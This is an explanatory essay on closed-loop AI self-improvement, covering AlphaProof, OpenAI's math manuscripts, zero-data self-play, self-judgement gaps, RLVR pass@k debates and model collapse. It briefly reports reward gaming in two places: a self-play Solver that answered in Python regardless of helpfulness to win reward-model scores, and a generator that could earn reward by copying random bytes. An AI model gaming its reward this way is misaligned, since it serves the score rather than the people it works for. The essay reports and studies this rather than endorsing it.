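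People translated the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean for AlphaProof. It solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five of more than 600 contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. For the hard problems, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on them before returning to the originals.

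Once it had the 80 million statements, this training loop needed no outside input. It shows that a broadly trained agent with an exact checker can keep improving by learning from its own proofs, which is close to what Schaul has in mind. But people had chosen the original problems because they were worth solving. Poesia's agent did not have that guidance.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an "internal frontier model". Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that they cover 372 of the about 4,000 problems the company posed to its agents, a success rate of roughly 9%. On average, a result took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with a publicly available model. One manuscript claims that the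 Riemann zeta function has no zeros where the real part exceeds 7/8, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis.

If most of these results hold up, they add far more to derivable knowledge than AlphaProof's did. But they are much weaker evidence about closed learning, because hardly anything is public about how the model learned. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) gives the one known detail, that training began on 28 August 2026. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's name, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Reports of the release also don't explain what data the model trained on, what it was rewarded for, or whether its training used Lean.

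OpenAI has used two different methods in its earlier work, and either could have produced the new model. The forum post *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* quotes the company's account of an older Lean prover that learned from each new proof it found, much like the agent in Schaul's example. But the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on olympiad problems in 2025 wrote its proofs in ordinary language and used no mathematical software, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

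It is also unclear who came up with the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians found some of them so specialised that they suspect the model posed them itself, and that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of what Poesia's agent does, and at research level. OpenAI has not published the prompts, the computing time for each problem or the problems the model failed to solve. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland argues that claims about a single agent solving a problem at the first attempt should count as unverified until others can run the model.

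At release, 127 of the 372 solved problems came with Lean code. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to the repository, so more than half still had no exact check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof (thezvi, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). The company revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and found only one with a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but also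 expects some serious errors.

Checking a proof in Lean does not verify a written version that differs from it. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published both a written proof and Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) finds that the Lean code often imposes stronger conditions on the derivatives of various functions than the written proof does. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs.

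An exact checker can determine whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether the statement expresses what the observer had in mind. Someone has to settle that before the system closes.

### Starting with no data at all

AlphaProof and probably OpenAI's model started with a lot of human mathematics, and even Poesia's agent started with axioms that mathematicians had chosen. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed almost all of this human input. Their system started with two small, randomly initialised neural networks and a simulated universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. The machine's role is similar to a checker's because it determines exactly what each program prints, so there is always a correct answer to learn from.

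One network, the generator, writes programs. The machine runs them, and each produces a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The other network, the learner, tries to predict each next byte and takes one training step on the results. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write programs like those that earned a high reward, and the next round begins. The researchers also mix in earlier programs and slightly altered copies of successful ones.

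The programming language has eight basic instructions, which move along a tape of numbers, raise or lower a number by one, repeat a group of instructions, and read or print a byte. The researchers added ten shortcuts for common combinations. The program +[.++] starts at zero, adds one, and then repeatedly prints the number and adds two, so it outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error.

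The reward is hard to design. The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner predicted badly. But a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by copying random bytes from its input, and the learner can never get better at predicting those. In the terms of Finzi and colleagues, the generator would raise the time-bounded entropy of the data without adding epiplexity. Poesia's agent could safely seek difficult conjectures because it counted only those it had proved, but no similar check screens out random bytes.

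Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program if learning from its output would change the learner in the same directions in which it has been changing for some time. Let θ_now be the learner's current weights and θ_past its weights halfway through the training so far. The reward for a program with output y is

r = |⟨∇L(y; θ_now), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

Here ∇L is the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the learner's loss on y would change if that weight changed slightly. P rescales each weight's movement as the training algorithm does. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the angle brackets do the same and then add up the results.

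Suppose the learner had only two weights, and since the halfway point the first had moved by 3 and the second had not moved. Ignoring P, an output with gradient (2, 0) would earn a reward of 6. An output with gradient (0, 2) would earn nothing, because it affects only the weight that has not moved. An output the learner has already mastered would earn almost nothing, because its gradient is close to (0, 0). The researchers expect random bytes to behave like the (0, 2) output, since their effects have no consistent direction and cancel out over time.

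Their tests support this choice of reward, but less clearly than the researchers suggest. They measured loss in bits per byte; uniform guessing among all 256 values gives a loss of 8. A learner with a million weights reached 5.34 on web text with this reward, compared with 7.75 when it trained on random programs without a generator. Reversing the sign of the reward gave 10.62, worse than guessing. But when the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs, so that a program's reward was unrelated to its output, the learner still reached 5.96. About three quarters of the gain on text therefore did not depend on rewarding the right programs. It may have come from the store of altered programs, which the researchers designed to keep a variety of lengths and loop depths. On pictures, little more than a third of the gain remained after the shuffling.

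### The scaling law

The main test was whether more self-play makes the learner better at predicting real data, none of which it had trained on. Cowsik and colleagues trained networks of several sizes, all below 25 million weights, and also averaged the predictions of separately trained copies. For each type of data they kept the results that no cheaper run had matched, and fitted the curve

L(C) = E + AC^(−α)

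L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, and E is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows. A sets the size of the part of the loss that computation can remove, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks. For web text, α = 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor.

The fitted exponents are similar to those that other researchers have published for training directly on natural data, and several are higher:

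| Data | α, self-play | α, training on natural data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small colour pictures | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C programs | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

These numbers are rough. Arranging the same pictures as bytes in a second way gave 0.066 instead of 0.145. The DNA curve may be steep partly because the DNA file uses only eight of the 256 byte values, and learning this alone would cut a learner's loss from 8 bits to 3.

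The exponents also measure only how fast each curve approaches its own floor, so a learner can improve quickly and still be much worse than another. Cowsik and colleagues compare exponents with those of natural-data training but do not tabulate the losses side by side, and they expect self-play to have a higher floor. On text, the million-weight learner reaches 5.34 bits per byte, which is worse than the 4.5 to 5 bits or so achievable from the frequencies of English characters alone. Large language models trained on text need less than one bit. The bigger self-play networks did better, but the curve for text gives no reason to think that they would ever catch up with a model trained on some English.

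The researchers explain the higher floor by dividing what a learner needs into universal structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, and contingent information about a particular world. Self-play can supply only the universal part. That English uses the word "the" is a contingent fact, and the learner can pick it up only from the passage in front of it. They extend a standard scaling formula to

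L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the size of the network, D_c the amount of contingent information, D_u the amount of universal structure, and A, B and C are constants. In self-play D_c does not grow, so they fold its term into a higher floor. If D_u grows as a power of training time, the loss then follows the kind of curve that they observed. This is a reasonable way to describe the results, but it doesn't explain them, because the power law for D_u is an assumption.

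A further experiment tested whether self-play helps a model learn from natural data later. The researchers trained a self-play learner with 24.4 million weights on real data and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. On recordings of everyday sounds, the self-play learner finished after 320 million tokens and the other network after 496 million. On pictures, they needed 421 million and 588 million tokens, respectively. The difference in loss had become much smaller by the end, so self-play mostly reduced the amount of data needed and did not lead to a much better model. The comparison leaves out the computation used for self-play.

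### What the self-play loop contributed

To test whether random programs would work as well as self-play, the researchers drew instructions at random until an end marker came up, which makes short programs more likely. The universal machine can run every possible program, so this fixed program prior gave the learner access to exactly the same programs as self-play, but the learner's loss fell much more slowly. Among 164 million random programs, more than self-play would produce in 53,000 rounds, the only recognisable mathematical sequences were arithmetic ones such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The trained generator had produced geometric sequences by round 256, and Fibonacci-like, quadratic and cubic ones by round 512.

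The generator also kept improving as a source of data. Cowsik and colleagues sampled programs from generators trained for different lengths of time, built a fixed dataset from each, and trained new learners on them. The data from longer training had higher epiplexity and led to better predictions on text, audio and images. This goes beyond the experiments of Finzi and colleagues, which used a fixed source of data, because the generator also learned, and what it learned depended on the learner's progress.

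The learner acquired some skills that training on a fixed source did not produce. After seeing enough examples in its input, it could reverse a string or look up an entry in a list with almost 100% accuracy, without further training. When adding two numbers, it first copied numbers it had just seen. After about four examples it began to get the lower half of the binary digits right, and after about eight the upper half too. Learners trained on random programs mostly failed at such tasks.

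Specialised data can still work better when they suit the task. The researchers also trained learners on sequences from random grammars, which are sets of rules that build long strings from nested parts, like clauses in a sentence. Those learners predicted text and code better than the self-play learners, but did much worse on images, music and speech.

Natural data influenced the experiment indirectly. The researchers chose the learning rates, the batch size and a setting that keeps the generator close to its starting point based on the learner's average loss on web text and DNA. They call this limited leakage and say that natural data never changed the weights directly. They also picked the reward after trying several. Choosing one of 1,000 settings adds at most 10 bits of information, far less than a body of text contains, but those bits may determine whether training succeeds. A stricter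 test would fix every setting before anyone looked at natural data.

### The objection that the checker is borrowed knowledge

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that any of the systems went beyond what people had given it. Players settled the rules of chess over centuries, and mathematicians took generations to develop the logic that Lean uses. On this view, the checker contains the most valuable knowledge in the system, and the agent only works out what that knowledge implies.

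People supplied the rules, but a short set of rules can determine a great deal. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and fix the result of perfect play from every position, yet nobody knows whether White can force a win from the start. Someone who has memorised the rules is still a beginner, so AlphaZero's skill was not already present in them. Cowsik and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's trained network is vastly larger than the program that produced it, because the network stores results that would take a huge amount of computation to work out again.

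Their comparison with random programs directly tests the objection. Both methods used the same machine, the same eight instructions and the same ten shortcuts. If the borrowed rules were enough to explain the result, the learner should have learned about as much from random programs as from self-play, but it learned much less from the random programs.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the choice of rules. Most rules of the same length as those of chess would make a dull game. The cellular automata that Finzi and colleagues tested had equally short rules but differed greatly in how much could be learned from them. Someone who picks a fruitful rule has contributed more than its length suggests, and may have spent years looking for it. People made such choices for every one of these systems, from the axioms that Poesia's agent started with to the million problems behind AlphaProof's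 training. A checker could not have made those choices, because it accepts dull theorems as well as deep ones.

The reply also works only where a short exact rule captures what the observer wants, which rules out fields such as law and history. A program that reliably judged legal or historical work would have to contain much of what a good lawyer or historian knows, and an agent that learned from it would mostly recover knowledge the program's designers had already put into it.

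## Feedback from the model's own judgement

Where no exact checker exists, a closed system needs another source of feedback, and one candidate is the model itself. It writes several answers, judges them, and learns from those it rates highly. This can help even when the model doesn't already know the right answer, because language models can sometimes recognise a good answer that they could not have come up with, as people often do.

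### Why judging can be easier than producing

Checking a solution often takes much less work than finding one, as with factoring. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) describes a similar difference inside a language model. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes" it chooses equally among three explanations, so each complete answer has a 20% probability. After "No" it gives the same explanation nine times out of ten, so that answer has a 36% probability. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it will start with "Yes" and miss its most probable answer. Calculating the probability of a given answer takes only some multiplication, but finding the most probable one can mean searching an enormous number of possibilities, and nobody knows a fast method that always works.

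Huang and colleagues use the word sharpening for any training that moves a model towards the answers it scores most highly itself. If r_self(y|x) is the model's own score for answer y to question x, the ideal sharpened model gives the answer

argmax_y r_self(y|x)

which is the y with the highest score. The score could be the answer's probability, or a mark that the model gives when someone asks it to act as a judge. After training, the model produces straight away an answer that it would previously have had to pick out from many. AlphaZero's network learned from its own search in much the same way, except that the rules of the game decided who had won.

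Sharpening makes what the model already holds easier to use but, as Huang and colleagues say, adds no information. How much it can bring out depends on how often the model already produces good answers. The simplest method samples N answers, keeps the one with the highest score and trains on it. If a good answer comes up 1% of the time, there is a 39% chance of getting at least one in 50 samples. If it comes up once in 100,000 times, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. Huang and colleagues prove that this method works when good answers are common enough, and that a form of reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can in theory work even when they are not.

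The theory assumes that the answers a model scores highly tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues tested this on six tasks with seven models and found that choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat picking the most likely word at each step.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model could gain from its own judgement. Let J(f) be the average performance of a model f, and let f_g be the same model after a judge g has filtered its answers. The generation-verification gap is

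gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so the researchers also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 21 correct ones and 28 wrong ones, so 43% of the accepted answers are correct. The gap is 13 points, and the relative gap is 18%. This judge makes many mistakes but is still useful because it accepts a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

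Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models, mostly on school mathematics. The smallest models had no gap with almost every method of judging, even though they got a fair number of answers right. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training. This trend favours Schaul's claim, since it suggests that larger models have more to gain from judging themselves.

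Two other tests show that the gain from filtering depends on the model's ability to check answers. On factual trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed this by less than one point. If a model has never learned who won a prize, it can't recognise the winner's name either. On four-by-four sudokus, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%, but the smaller models gained nothing, probably because they couldn't check the solutions, even though checking a sudoku is easy in theory.

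### When the judge repeats its mistakes

After the model learns to imitate the accepted answers, it can write new ones and judge those too. If the judge's mistakes were independent in every round, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Accuracy would rise from 30% to 43%, then 57%, then 70%, and would pass 99% after ten rounds.

But the same model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it accepted a fallacy once, it will probably accept it again. In the extreme case, its verdict on a given answer never changes, so after the first round it accepts everything it writes, and accuracy stays at 43%.

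The model can also get worse. Suppose the judge always accepts the most convincing 30% of the wrong answers, and one in seven of the others. It still accepts 40% of the wrong answers overall, so the first round gives the same result as before. But if it keeps rejecting 30% of the correct answers at random, the convincing wrong answers become more common relative to the correct ones with each further round.

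| Round | Independent mistakes | Verdicts never change | Some wrong answers always convince |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 57% | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 70% | 43% | 33% |

All three judges have the same accuracy in the first round, so measuring a judge once doesn't show how long it will stay useful. Taking a majority vote over many of the judge's answers removes random mistakes but keeps any mistake the model makes most of the time. This is one reason training on majority votes can collapse.

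Song and colleagues repeated the process on school mathematics with models of 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and larger models did not keep improving for longer. For two of the models, part of the early gain came only from learning to write answers in the required format.

The variety of answers shrank too. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

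Different judging methods make partly different mistakes, so combining them helps. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods each gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7. The improvement is small, as expected when the same model makes all the judgements.

### Knights and knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby et al., 2026) compares a model's own judgement with oracle supervision, or training on labels from known correct answers. The model received puzzles without solutions and had to generate the rest of its training data. This setup would be closed in Schaul's sense if the system contained the puzzles from the start.

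The puzzles concern an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Anna says, "Ben and I are both knaves." If she were a knight, her statement would be true and she would be a knave, which is impossible. So she is a knave, her statement is false, and Ben must be a knight. The puzzles get harder as the number of people rises, and each has exactly one solution.

For each puzzle, the model wrote eight answers and judged each of them 16 times. In the main runs, an answer counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and as bad if at least 60% were unfavourable, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then trained the model on pairs of a good answer y_w and a bad answer y_l, using a method called direct preference optimisation. It reduces the loss

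−log σ(β log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

Here π gives the probabilities from the model being trained, and π_ref gives those from the model before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the trained model stays to the original. The loss falls when the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with two to eight. In the curriculum runs, a second stage of training added puzzles with four or five people. The table compares each run with a run of the same kind that used correct labels. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are families of openly available models, and the number before the B is a model's size in billions of weights.

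| Model and training | Before | Own judgement | Correct labels | Share of the labels' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one round | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B, curriculum | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one round | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

The two larger Gemma models got about three fifths of the benefit of correct labels without seeing any. The Qwen model got much less, so size alone doesn't determine how useful a model's judgement is. Qi and colleagues report a remaining gap of 8 to 13 points, but they compare every run of the 4B model with the two-stage run on correct labels. Between matching runs, the gap was 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 points after the curriculum.

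The Gemma figures also make self-judgement look slightly better than it is, because they come from whichever voting threshold worked best. With the other three thresholds, the 1B model was less accurate after training than before. A closed system could not use the test results to choose a threshold.

Repeating the process on the same puzzles gave smaller and smaller gains. The 4B model reached 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. The three-round result is close to the 46.6% from one round with correct labels. When the second of two rounds used correct labels, accuracy reached 53.2%.

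In the curriculum, correct labels mattered most in the second stage, when the puzzles were harder. A model that used its own judgement in the first stage and correct labels in the second reached 53.3%, the same as one that had correct labels throughout. With the order reversed, the best result was 48.0%.

### How good the judge was

Qi and colleagues also tested the judge on 100 answers, half of them correct. The 4B model accepted 26 of the 50 correct answers and 21 of the 50 wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Checking an answer to one of these puzzles is easy in principle, because it only requires going through the statements one at a time, but the model was bad at it, like the small models that could not check a sudoku.

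After one round of training, the judge accepted 31 correct answers and only 9 wrong ones. It had improved along with the writer, which the simple examples above don't allow for. This is encouraging for Schaul's argument, which requires feedback that stays useful as the agent gets better. But later rounds brought little improvement, so a better judge did not keep the process going.

Larger models were not reliably good judges either. The 27B Gemma model's accuracy on 60 of these puzzles ranged from 68% to 90%, depending on the wording of the request.

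The researchers also let the model criticise its own answers and try again. A wrong answer followed by a corrected one became a training pair. Without correct labels, the model itself decided which answers were wrong. Training on these pairs raised the 12B model from 47.5% to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached by training on correct labels without revision. The 4B model reached 42.2%, and the 1B model did not improve. In a test of 100 answers, one revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 correct ones. For the 1B model, the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers were close.

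Small models have trouble explaining their mistakes even when given the solution. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights the correct answers to questions they had got wrong, and asked them to write themselves hints that did not reveal the answer. The hints raised accuracy by only 4.4 points on average, and longer hints tended to help less. This was not a closed system, because the correct answers came from outside, but it suggests that a small model's criticism may be of little use even when its verdict is right.

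Self-judgement achieved much less outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on 20,000 samples built from general reasoning questions, many without answers that a program could check. These open-ended questions are closer than logic puzzles to what Schaul has in mind. The model's score on one set of mathematics problems rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, but its score on another set, of school mathematics, did not improve. Doubling the training data brought little further gain and lowered some scores.

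### Did the model learn anything new?

The 4B model's pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1% over three rounds, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On the mathematics problems, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%. Qi and colleagues conclude that the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, which is what sharpening predicts.

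However, pass@32 is a weak test on these puzzles. A puzzle with n people has only 2ⁿ possible answers, so 32 blind guesses will almost always include the solution when there are two or three people. Blind guessing would score about 60% on average across the puzzle sizes in the test. A score of 78% therefore doesn't show that the model could reason its way to all those solutions before training.

Results on the harder puzzles give some evidence of real progress. After the curriculum, the model solved 20.6% of the puzzles with six to eight people, up from 10.3%, although it had trained only on puzzles with five or fewer. When trained with correct labels in both stages, it solved 28.2%.

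### Language Self-Play

In the puzzle experiments, people supplied the questions. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model write the questions too. One copy of a 3-billion-weight Llama model both wrote requests, as the Challenger, and responded to them, as the Solver.

For each request q, the Solver wrote several responses, and a reward model scored them. The Solver learned to prefer responses that scored above the average, V(q). The Challenger received −V(q), so it learned to write requests that the Solver handled badly. In some early experiments, the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the Solver answered most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful. The researchers then added a score from the original Llama model, which judged each exchange on seven points such as clarity and helpfulness.

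Another language model judged the trained models' answers against the original's on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. Because of ties, the original model wins a third of the time against itself. Self-play raised the win rate against the original to 40.6%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written requests raised it to 40.9%. So, at least for this purpose, the practice material the model wrote for itself worked about as well as material written by people.

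Much of the feedback came from outside the agent, though. The reward model was a separate network that others had trained on preference data. The researchers also tried two reward models and found that only one led to better results on AlpacaEval, which a closed system could not have found out.

The seven-point score tests the model's own judgement. Without it, self-play from the original model reached a win rate of 40.1%, almost as high as with it. The score made more difference when self-play started from the model already trained on human-written requests. There, the win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it. Kuba and colleagues say that with the score, training could continue more or less indefinitely. But training can continue without further improving the model, and even the version with the score got worse on one group of requests.

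### Does better feedback add abilities?

The limits so far could come from inaccurate judgement. If so, a model that learns from exact checks should acquire new abilities, whereas one that learns from its own judgement only sharpens old ones. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether this happens, based on experiments in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after such training. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another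 experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

A small example shows how this can happen. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the original model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 has risen from 26% to 47.5%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

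Yue and colleagues give further evidence that the models had these abilities before training. The original models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could, and they assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The original model had solved 25 of these in school mathematics, and for 24 of them at least one solution contained valid reasoning.

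Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k at every k tested. The smaller model could therefore learn to solve more problems, but the extra knowledge came from another model. Each of six training algorithms also left plenty of room for sharpening, with the trained model's pass@1 still more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256.

One reply is that the training runs were too short. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reports that Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training could eventually do this.

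### The replies of 2026

Several later studies find that models learn to solve some new problems during training but become unable to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) looks at problems that the original model failed to solve in 256 attempts. A noticeable share of them became solvable during training, but the model also lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight of the model's attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

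The second result is more convincing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In a fresh set of 256 attempts, it would solve about a quarter of such problems without having learned anything. Counting newly solved problems can therefore exaggerate what training added. Comparing the two models' overall pass@256 avoids this error.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes the same kind of training on a much larger model, with a trillion weights. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper calls this expansion followed by sharpening. But it also describes the early gains as "latent capabilities" that training unlocked, which is very close to what the other side means by sharpening.

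*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the shrinking range of problems a model can solve to treating all problems alike in training. If the original model solves a problem only occasionally, pushing it towards its most common answers can eliminate the correct one. The paper proposes protecting such problems during training, and finds that most of the benefit comes from preserving the model's ability to solve them. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for why models both gain and lose abilities. It finds that training leaves the model's internal representations largely unchanged, so the model improves mostly on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend what it can solve, but it then forgets some easy ones. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks it forgets less, and pass@k can rise.

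Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with one billion weights through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the pass@256 result as proof that the knowledge was already there, but a rise in pass@256 is what we would expect if training had added knowledge. Their better evidence comes from simple classifiers trained to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. These worked about equally well at every stage, so training had apparently not changed how the model represents mistakes.

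These results conflict less than their titles suggest. RLVR can make a model solve problems that it almost never solved before, but its gains in pass@k have been modest compared with those in pass@1, and ordinary training tends to make the model worse at solving some other problems. Exact feedback does not remove the limits seen with self-judgement.

### When an answer is already there

The dispute also depends on what counts as a model already having an ability. A language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so given enough attempts it would write any proof that fits within its length limit. Yue and colleagues recognise this and use numbers of attempts that people could realistically run, but any such number is a choice.

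The same was true of AlphaZero. Its random network gave every legal move some chance at the start, so it could in principle have played every game that it later won, but it did not yet know how to play chess. Schaul's claim concerns what an observer sees, and an observer who tests the agent will see a new ability if training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in two.

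A low starting probability of success still matters because the agent can't learn from a success until it has one. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, eight attempts give it less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once. If it succeeds only once in a billion attempts, it will almost never receive a reward. AlphaZero won some games from the beginning because its opponent was equally weak, but a language agent has to find problems of the right difficulty on its own.

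## Keeping self-generated data broad

A chess agent that plays only against itself could end up always opening with the king's pawn. The rules would correctly score every game it played, and it might become very strong in the positions that follow. But it would get no feedback on games it didn't play, so it would learn much less about games that open with the queen's pawn, and it would play worse if an observer began a test game that way.

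Schaul's coverage condition is hard to keep meeting because each time the agent learns from its own output, its next output can become narrower. Some of this narrowing is due to chance and would happen even if the agent copied its data without bias.

### How sampling loses rare cases

Suppose that one in 1,000 texts in the initial data is about some unusual subject. A model that has learned the proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. The chance that none of them is about that subject is

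(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model learns only from these texts and copies their proportions exactly, it will give the subject a probability of zero, and the subject will never come back.

Of 100 such subjects, about 37 disappear in the first generation. Many of the others survive with only one or two texts, so they can easily be lost in the next round of sampling. On average, about 53 are gone after two generations and 84 after ten. But the survivors become more common, so unusual subjects still make up about a tenth of all texts on average. Someone who measured only the total amount of unusual material would not notice the loss.

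With a larger sample of 10,000 texts per generation, the chance of missing a given subject in the first generation falls below 1 in 20,000, but subjects ten times rarer then face the same risk as before. Real language models also don't copy proportions exactly. They give some probability to texts they have never seen, which can let a missing subject reappear but can also introduce new errors.

Quantities that vary continuously lose their extremes in a similar way. Take a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n numbers from it, work out their average x̄, and fit a new bell curve with variance

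s² = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²

The numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, as this identity shows:

Σ (x_i − μ)² = Σ (x_i − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

On average, the left side equals nσ² and the last term equals σ². The remaining term must therefore average (n − 1)σ², which gives

E[s²] = (1 − 1/n)σ²

If each fit uses n numbers drawn from the previous curve, the expected variance after t generations is (1 − 1/n)^t times the original. With n = 100, it falls to about half after 69 generations.

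Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average variance, but the variance still disappears in nearly every run. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose mean is 1. Suppose for simplicity that the factor is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average over many runs stays constant, but a run with one of each ends at 0.75 times its initial variance, and a run with ten of each ends at about 0.06 times. A few runs with enormous variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink towards zero.

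### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove that this happens to the Gaussian with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) adds bounds on how fast it happens. Shumailov and colleagues use the term model collapse for the general process in which models trained on their predecessors' output gradually lose the original distribution. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Sampling is the main cause, but a model that cannot represent the data properly, or a training method that fits the data badly, can make the errors worse.

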